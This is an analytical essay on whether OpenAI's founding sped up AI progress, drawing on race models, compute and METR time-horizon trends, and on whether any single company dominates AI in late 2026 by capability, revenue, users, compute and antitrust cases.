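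A third team lowers the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot (µ = 4) and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. But each extra rival also makes every team less careful, and with seven teams this second effect is much stronger than the first.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, an extra team always makes things worse, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows and a larger field makes a close second more likely. Frontier labs are probably closer to this case, since they can all try each other's released models, although they know less about the models their rivals keep private.

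In this model, a team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting precautions. Founding OpenAI would therefore have been most dangerous if Musk was right that Google had a monopoly, because OpenAI would have been Google's first rival. But Google already had rivals, so adding another probably increased the danger less.

Enmity between teams matters too, and Musk felt a lot of it toward DeepMind. In 2016 he told his colleagues that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news. In the example with two teams and a µ of 2, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 19% to 33%. However, the model leaves out most of what worried OpenAI's founders. If a company builds AI without an accident and then uses it to rule everyone else, in the model that outcome is a success that only the losing teams dislike.

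*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to share very large profits. This makes losing less painful, which lowers enmity. Under the paper's payoff formula, two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a µ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, can each expect a payoff of about 0.58. They might want an agreement to take every precaution, because each could then expect 0.75, but either team could improve its own chances by cheating.

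In the model, teams choose their safety level once, by calculation, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a real race keep reacting to each other. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk for the player who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices depended on how the participants had started, what their opponents did and whether they feared falling behind, as well as how they felt about risk.

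So a newcomer's behaviour may matter as much as its entry. Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022 because its staff feared setting off the kind of reaction the experiment found. But the experiment can't show the effect of a third competitor, because everyone played in pairs. Its players also bore only their own risks, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everybody, so real companies have even less reason to be careful.

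Neither the model nor the experiment measures time, but if a higher winning score in the model means an earlier finish, extra teams do bring AI sooner. The best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and it also takes fewer precautions. When µ is 2 and each team knows only its own capability, the average winning score rises from 0.52 with two teams to 1.11 with five. The model ends when one team wins, so it doesn't show whether progress would keep getting faster year after year.

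### Compute and money

If OpenAI had sped up the whole field, one might expect growth to steepen after its founding in 2015 or after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Training compute is the best measure for checking this because the records start well before OpenAI.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in 2022 that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It later repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates, running to 2024, and found growth of 4.1 times a year. There is no sign of a break at either date. Epoch AI estimates slightly faster growth for frontier language models alone, at five times a year since 2020, but that is a different group of models.

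The steady trend is evidence against the idea that OpenAI permanently raised the pace, but it doesn't rule it out. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending and only part of it to better hardware. Spending can't grow several times over every year without new funding. OpenAI's early language models gave investors a reason to pay for bigger ones. Without those models, growth might have slowed around 2020, so OpenAI may have sped AI up by keeping the trend going.

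Chip sales jumped after ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power AI companies added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The timing fits a rush to compete with OpenAI. But Nvidia had announced its H100 chip months before ChatGPT was released, and each H100 was much more powerful than the chip it replaced, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Training compute did not jump in the same way, presumably in part because companies needed many of the new chips to answer users' questions.

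Frontier AI companies' revenue, which helps pay for compute, has grown faster each year. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about ten times a year and OpenAI three to four times. If Anthropic counts as one of OpenAI's effects, as Musk thinks it should, this is some of the better evidence for his claim. However, the figures measure only sales and start after ChatGPT's release.

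### Capabilities

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what they can do. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

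*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its tasks and got the following doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November the doubling time was about 110 days. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. January's revision alone had shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The November estimate uses different tasks, so its longer doubling time doesn't mean that progress slowed during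 2026.

The time horizons METR measures have clearly grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. But the measurements start four years after OpenAI was founded, so they can't show what happened at that time. The first three models in the long-run trend (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) are all OpenAI's, so the data include no trend from before OpenAI's models to compare them with.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three. The change came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They jumped ahead of older models and then improved two to three times as fast. The gains were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which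 models get only five tries and no outside tools.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The clearest break in the capability data therefore began with an OpenAI product, which is the best evidence in these trends that the company affected the pace of AI progress. But Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek released their own reasoning models within five months. Even if they copied the idea, they could hardly have done so that quickly unless they were already working on something similar. Without OpenAI, the same break would probably have come somewhat later.

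### The speed-up inside Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

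The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then. METR guessed that AI helping with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue from public models alone that progress was steady apart from one jump. Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to argue. But when METR included every developer's models, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Anthropic may therefore have sped up more than the industry did, or its older models may have been better than their scores suggested.

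Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. So the company at least believes that one laboratory's knowledge can speed up others, which is how Musk thinks OpenAI and Anthropic affected the field.

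Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes faster progress only partly to AI labour. He thinks progress also became easier, for example because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) worked so well. He also notes that more research labour roughly doubled Anthropic's speed without the company running into a shortage of compute. If extra researchers speed up progress without many more chips, OpenAI could have sped AI up even when it was small. However, OpenAI hired some of its best people from Google, and hiring them sped up the field only to the extent that they achieved more at OpenAI than they would have at Google.

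Neither METR's trend nor its study of Anthropic can isolate OpenAI's effect. Both describe only a world in which OpenAI exists, and the speed-up at Anthropic began ten years after OpenAI's founding. AI that is good at research would presumably speed up research no matter who built it.

OpenAI may still have caused that AI to arrive sooner. The speed-up would then have begun sooner too, so progress today would be faster than it would have been without OpenAI. But the world without OpenAI would go through the same speed-up later. When progress speeds up further progress, an earlier arrival can therefore look like a faster pace. To tell an earlier arrival from a faster pace, one would have to compare the two worlds when their AI was equally capable, rather than on the same date.

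### What one year is worth

Even a modest shift in dates now makes a large difference. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double about 3.3 times a year, which makes them about ten times as long. If everything had happened exactly one year later without OpenAI, the best public models would now have a time horizon of about 2.7 hours instead of about 27. At the older doubling time of seven months, the same delay would have made only a threefold difference.

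OpenAI's founding could have quickened the pace of AI progress, rather than only making AI arrive earlier. In a hypothetical example, two worlds start level, but the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months in one and every seven months in the other. After a year, the slower world is 11 months behind, and its models handle tasks a third as long. After two years, it is 23 months behind, and its models handle tasks about a ninth as long. If OpenAI's founding had changed the pace by anything like this much in 2015, its effect by now would be enormous.

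The tenfold figure is fairly robust for METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in the November figure, in either direction, would put the difference at roughly eight to thirteen times. The time horizons themselves are much less certain.

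But a model with ten times the time horizon isn't ten times as useful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A year's delay would probably make much less difference in an ordinary office than the tenfold figure suggests, though Naam's comparison doesn't undermine METR's results on its own tasks.

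### Reasons to think OpenAI mattered

Brin's admission that Google invested too little in the transformer is the strongest support for Musk's claim. On this view, OpenAI's contribution was to bet that a known design would keep improving if it were made much bigger. It was not obvious in 2018 or 2019 that it would, and Brin was in a good position to know that Google hadn't made the bet with the same conviction.

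The timing of the first large language models fits Musk's account. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020. DeepMind, which had Google's money and chips, published its own very large language model, Gopher, about eighteen months later. Some of that gap reflects when DeepMind chose to publish. But DeepMind knew by then that GPT-3 worked, which made its own attempt less risky, so without OpenAI the wait might have been longer.

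Hassabis and Reuters also think OpenAI made a difference. Hassabis blames ChatGPT for the commercial race, and Reuters credits the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. The best argument that OpenAI made progress faster, as well as making AI arrive earlier, is that spin-offs such as Anthropic and the investors who came in after ChatGPT led to more well-funded teams trying more ideas at once.

It is uncertain how much OpenAI's spin-offs sped up AI, because laboratories compete for the same researchers and chips. When Amodei and his colleagues left, Anthropic gained researchers that OpenAI lost. A split speeds up the field only if the two companies together raise more money, try more varied ideas or work harder than the one company would have. Anthropic's later fundraising suggests that the two did raise more money, but Anthropic raised most of its money after ChatGPT had made investors eager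 to fund almost any good AI laboratory.

### Reasons to think it changed little

OpenAI probably sped AI up by more than Pichai's estimate that Google was only a few months from launching its own chatbot would suggest. His estimate covers only the effect of releasing ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, there would also have been no GPT-3 for Google to respond to and no group of people who had learned to build it at OpenAI.

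Before he founded OpenAI, Altman thought AI was coming anyway, and much of the history supports him. Once Google had published the transformer, anyone with enough money could have scaled it up, and several people with the skill to do it were leaving Google regardless of OpenAI. Shazeer's company, Character.AI, opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The chatbot was mainly for entertainment, but its release shows that Google's caution would not have kept chatbots from the public for many years.

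Cheaper computing also supports this side of the argument. As chips improve, a smaller company can afford an experiment that only Google could afford a few years earlier, so somebody would eventually have built a model like GPT-3. But cheaper computing isn't enough to make the case on its own, because Epoch AI found that most of the growth in training compute came from spending more, and waiting for chips to get cheaper would have taken much longer.

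Hassabis is partly on this side too, since he says the other major laboratories already had equivalents of ChatGPT. He can believe this and still blame ChatGPT for the rush that followed.

Without OpenAI, chatbots as good as ChatGPT would most likely have reached the public one or two years later. A few months seems too short, since it leaves out OpenAI's work on scaling, and five years seems too long given how many people at Google knew how to build them. The effect on research is harder to estimate, but it was probably largest before ChatGPT. Since then, so many laboratories have pursued the same kind of work that any one of them matters less.

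### Time to adapt

Even if OpenAI did speed up AI, that might not have been bad. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that releasing successively better models gives people, governments and institutions time to understand AI and adjust. If laboratories had kept their chatbots private until 2026, the public might have first met AI in a far more powerful form. The letter asking for a pause came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and it is hard to imagine so much public concern about a product that nobody outside a laboratory could use.

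Early release gives people more time to prepare only if it brings harmless models forward by more than dangerous ones. Suppose ChatGPT made chatbots widely available a year early but made a dangerous AI arrive only three months early. Society would have gained nine months of preparation. If the investment boom brought the dangerous AI forward by a year too, society gained nothing, and safety researchers who had started work before ChatGPT lost a year.

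OpenAI also suggested that reaching AGI sooner might make the final stage slower and safer. The later AGI comes, the more chips the world will have built up, and whoever discovers the right method could run it on all of them at once. Progress can't leap ahead so suddenly while chips are scarce. This argument is reasonable if OpenAI's actions don't affect the supply of chips. But the surge in chip sales after ChatGPT suggests that releasing AI early makes companies buy chips faster, and OpenAI has itself spent heavily on building up the supply. The argument is therefore a much weaker defence of OpenAI than it was in early 2023.

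### Evidence that could settle it

Google's internal records would be the most useful evidence. Its managers must have budgeted for language models before ChatGPT, and may have set dates for releasing a chatbot. A plan from mid-2022 to launch one in early 2023 would support Pichai, while a plan to wait several years, or no plan, would support Brin. Lawsuits have made some of Google's and Microsoft's emails public, so more internal documents may come out.

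Separating OpenAI's effect on research from its effect on products would require knowing when and why Google and DeepMind first decided to train models on the scale of GPT-3. If they approved the compute before they saw OpenAI's results, OpenAI probably changed little. If they approved it afterwards and their documents cite GPT-3 as the reason, the case for a large effect is much stronger.

METR could also test older models that Google never released, if Google still has them and agreed to share them. That would add early data points from outside OpenAI to the capability trend. If Google's private models in 2020 and 2021 kept up with GPT-3, Hassabis's claim that the labs were level would be true of research as well as chatbots. Even then, it would be harder to show that OpenAI sped AI up. The most useful evidence would be records of particular discoveries, showing whether competitors found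 the same methods independently and how long they took.

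## Does one company dominate AI in late 2026?

No single company dominates AI in late 2026. Anthropic has the highest-scoring public model, OpenAI has the most popular chatbot and Google owns the most AI chips. The News International's version of Musk's claim, that an effort to prevent one company's dominance may have caused it, is therefore wrong about both the outcome and what he said. It is closest to true for consumer chatbots, where ChatGPT still had most of the market at the start of the year.

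### Capability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of programming, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. In mid-November 2026, the best models from three companies scored within four points of each other.

| Company | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
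| Meta | Muse family | 50 at most (October) |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 (October) |

The lead also changes hands quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on 27 October with a score of 58. A day later Google overtook it with a model that scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although only selected users could try it at first. Within three weeks Anthropic and OpenAI had both released better models, so the leading company can't ignore its rivals.

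The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but notes that it was bad at software engineering. In the previous generation of models, OpenAI was also slightly ahead on Epoch AI's capability index, where GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In October, five companies each had the top model on at least one of Artificial Analysis's own nine tests.

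Anthropic's leading model is also expensive to use. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per task, about four times that of Gemini 4 Neon. Many customers will accept a slightly weaker model at a quarter of the price, which limits what Anthropic can charge.

Chinese companies are further behind, though how far is uncertain. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed several of its tests on 27 October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, though the models were no worse than the day before. Developers may have trained the open-weight models on material too similar to the old public tests, which would help less now that 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. The new tests may also be harder and so separate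 strong models better.

The 12-point gap understated how far open-weight models trailed, because it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had not yet released for download. The best downloadable models scored 32, less than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Musk's suggestion in July that Moonshot was getting quite close to Anthropic looks optimistic given the October scores, although Kimi beat every other model on one test of work in a computer terminal.

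These scores cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep stronger models for internal use, so one of them could be much further ahead than its public products suggest.

### Revenue

Anthropic probably has the highest revenue of the companies that mainly sell AI models. In April 2026 it reported annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of more than $30 billion. OpenAI had said a week earlier that it was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Anthropic has since grown quickly, taking in $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

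Anthropic and OpenAI count sales differently, however. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts the full price that the customer pays and treats the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of what Microsoft sells. Anthropic's lead in April was therefore smaller than it looked, and may not have existed. Google doesn't publish separate revenue for Gemini, so a complete comparison is impossible.

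Shares of business spending are easier to compare. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it has a reason to present the company favourably, but the change over time is large enough to be informative. Menlo estimates that OpenAI led this market in 2023 with 50%, while Anthropic had 12%, so OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years.

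### Users

OpenAI is much further ahead with the public. It said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT every week. Google reported that month that its Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. A monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count leaves out, so OpenAI's lead was larger than the gap between these numbers.

According to the web analytics company Similarweb, ChatGPT had about 87% of visits to chatbot websites in January 2025 and Gemini had about 6%. A year later ChatGPT had about 65% and Gemini about 22%, while DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and the others each had less than 4%. These figures exclude people who use an app or who use Gemini inside Google's other products, so Google's true share is probably higher.

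ChatGPT came close to dominating the chatbot market in early 2025, and its 65% share is still large. But people can switch chatbots in a minute, usually for free, and many use more than one. OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025 suggests that it felt pressure from Google and no longer fully dominated even this market.

### Compute

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because it designs its own TPU chips. Epoch AI measures compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. By this measure, Google probably had around 5 million, while Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

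Google's lead over Meta in computing power has shrunk since 2017. Sutskever estimated that year that Google Brain had five to seven times as many GPUs as Facebook, and counting TPUs would make that lead larger. By the end of 2025, Google had about twice Meta's compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Google rents out part of what it owns, so a company's share of chips owned can differ widely from its share of compute used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' AI, including recommendation systems and smaller models.

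### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market. The squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an index of 3,000. A single company with the whole market would give 10,000, the maximum, and thousands of tiny companies would give a number close to zero.

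Squaring gives large companies more weight. If the four companies instead had 70, 10, 10 and 10%, the index would be 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, so an index of 3,000 is equivalent to about 3.3 equal-sized companies.

Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800, the equivalent of between five and six equal companies. Officials presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100. A merger between companies with shares *a* and *b* raises it by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² is that much larger than *a*² + *b*². If the two smallest companies in the first example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, so officials would presume harm, though the companies could try to prove them wrong.

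The shares above give very different results for different parts of the AI industry:

| Market | Largest company | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites, January 2025 | OpenAI, 87% | Over 7,500 |
| Visits to chatbot websites, January 2026 | OpenAI, 65% | About 4,700 |
| Business spending on language models, 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | About 2,800 |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | About 1,300 |

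The spending figure is 40² + 27² + 21², or 2,770, plus a small amount for the remaining 12% of the market. The compute figure depends on a rough estimate for Google, but the index would still be below 1,400 if Google had the equivalent of 6 million H100s instead of 5 million.

Chatbots and business spending are both well above the 1,800 threshold, while compute is below it. Each market has a different largest company. The strongest case that OpenAI dominates AI comes from chatbots, and the strongest case against it comes from business spending, where OpenAI is second and has been losing ground.

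A narrow definition of the market can guarantee a high index. With three companies, the index can't fall below about 3,333, however evenly they divide their customers, and with five it can't fall below 2,000. A market defined as only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will therefore always count as highly concentrated. The index is lower if the market includes every company that sells an AI model, even those that run free Chinese ones.

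The market could also be defined more broadly, which would help OpenAI's case. Many people ask ChatGPT questions they would once have typed into Google. If chatbots and search engines belong to the same market, Google dominates it, because it handles roughly 90% of ordinary searches, and OpenAI is its strongest challenger in many years.

### Whether OpenAI challenged Google

A federal judge has already considered how serious that challenge is. In August 2024, Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in a ruling on 2 September 2025, writing that the rise of generative AI "changed the course of this case".

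When Mehta heard the original case in 2023, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the hearings on remedies in spring 2025, chatbots were a main subject of the testimony. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen the previous month for the first time in more than 20 years, which he attributed to AI. Mehta concluded that chatbots had not replaced search engines, but that the AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, with the possible exception of Microsoft.

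He therefore chose milder remedies. Google may keep paying for default placement but can't make exclusive deals, and the ban covers its Gemini app as well as search. It must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include OpenAI. An OpenAI executive had testified that the company asked Google for access to its search results in 2024 and that Google refused. OpenAI still needed help supplying ChatGPT with current information, even though the chatbot was strong enough to worry Google.

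Mehta's ruling is good evidence that OpenAI became a counterweight to Google, because he had heard months of testimony and neither side in the case was trying to defend Musk's account of OpenAI. It also means OpenAI's success helped Google, because without a plausible challenger, Mehta would have had a stronger reason to break Google up.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed soon afterwards because it wanted tougher remedies. The appeals court in Washington does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it throws out the finding that Google broke the law, OpenAI could lose its right to the search data.

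Google has recovered well since the ruling. In January 2026 Apple chose Gemini as the basis for a new version of Siri, even though ChatGPT was already built into the iPhone. Google fell behind again that summer, but by mid-November it had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The newest slightly outscored the best public Claude models on a set of programming tasks and cost about half as much per task or less. Google had neglected programming the year before. Kan and colleagues, however, called the new model "still overrated".

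OpenAI challenged Google without displacing it. Google is a close third in capability by one measure, second in chatbots and first in compute, and it still has its search business. It is weaker relative to its rivals than it was in 2015, but it has much more compute and money than it did then.

### The lawsuit over chatbots

Two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of unlawful dominance. X Corp, which runs his social network, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. The case is separate from Musk's personal lawsuit over OpenAI's charity and from his claims about its alliance with Microsoft.

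The companies objected to a deal under which Apple built ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and other devices. They said ChatGPT already had at least 80% of the chatbot market and that the deal protected that share. An iPhone owner who asks Siri a hard question can send it to ChatGPT without opening another app, so fewer people try Grok. OpenAI also receives more questions from users, which can help it improve its model, while rivals receive fewer. The companies also complained that Apple had favoured ChatGPT over Grok in its App Store.

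The claimed 80% share was reasonable when the companies sued, judging by Similarweb's figures, but was out of date within months. A large share is not illegal in itself under American law. The companies have to show that OpenAI gained or kept its position by shutting rivals out, not simply by having a product people preferred. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before Apple added it to the iPhone, so the deal can't explain most of its success.

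On 14 September 2026 Musk's companies moved to drop their claims against Apple. They gave no reason in the court filing but said they would continue against OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The next day OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the terms of the agreement with Apple, arguing that the agreement might undermine the companies' case against OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported.

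The court refused to let OpenAI see the settlement terms because it did not consider the settlement relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. OpenAI's request was reasonable, because if Apple had agreed to offer Grok alongside ChatGPT, for example, Musk's companies would find it harder to argue that they were still shut out. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Apple conceded anything.

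The remaining claim is that OpenAI used its deal with Apple to monopolise chatbots. OpenAI denies this and has described the lawsuit as part of Musk's "ongoing pattern of harassment". Before Apple settled, it argued that the deal was never exclusive and that it planned to add other chatbots. Apple's later agreement with Google supports that defence, although a lawyer for Musk could reply that adding Gemini to the iPhone does not help smaller rivals such as Grok.

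The court case against OpenAI looks like weak evidence that one company dominates AI. Even a ruling that OpenAI broke the law would cover chatbots and a deal made in 2024, not programming tools, business customers or chips. Musk's own view that Anthropic leads the field is also hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI dominates it. OpenAI could still dominate consumer chatbots with a weaker model, but it would be harder to explain how it dominated AI as a whole.

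European regulators have not singled out a dominant assistant either. The European Union's Digital Markets Act lets them impose special rules on very large technology platforms, including virtual assistants. By September 2026 they had not applied those rules to any assistant, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). That may only mean that regulators are slow, since ChatGPT has been very large for several years.

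### Concentration in a few companies

AI is concentrated in a small group of companies, and their share of compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This helps explain why Chinese companies have trouble matching the best American models.

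The companies that own the chips and those with the best models depend on each other. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX bought it, was the only major independent laboratory that owned most of the compute it used. A laboratory that rents its chips will struggle to dominate the industry, because its suppliers could raise their prices or keep the chips for themselves. But this arrangement also gives a few cloud companies influence over nearly every leading laboratory.

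The Herfindahl–Hirschman index treats every company as fully independent, so it doesn't account for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI or Google's stake in Anthropic. These stakes give Microsoft and Google less reason to compete hard with the companies they partly own. The effect is probably small, because each keeps all the profit from its own products but only part of the profit from its rival's. A version of the index that adjusts for shared ownership would give a higher number for business spending than 2,800.

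One company could still come to dominate AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expects that to continue in 2026. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, the lab with the best internal model could get far ahead, and its rivals would see little of its progress until it released something. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its rate of progress, which gives this concern some empirical support. But Anthropic's public lead has been small so far, and Google and OpenAI were both improving quickly in the autumn of 2026.
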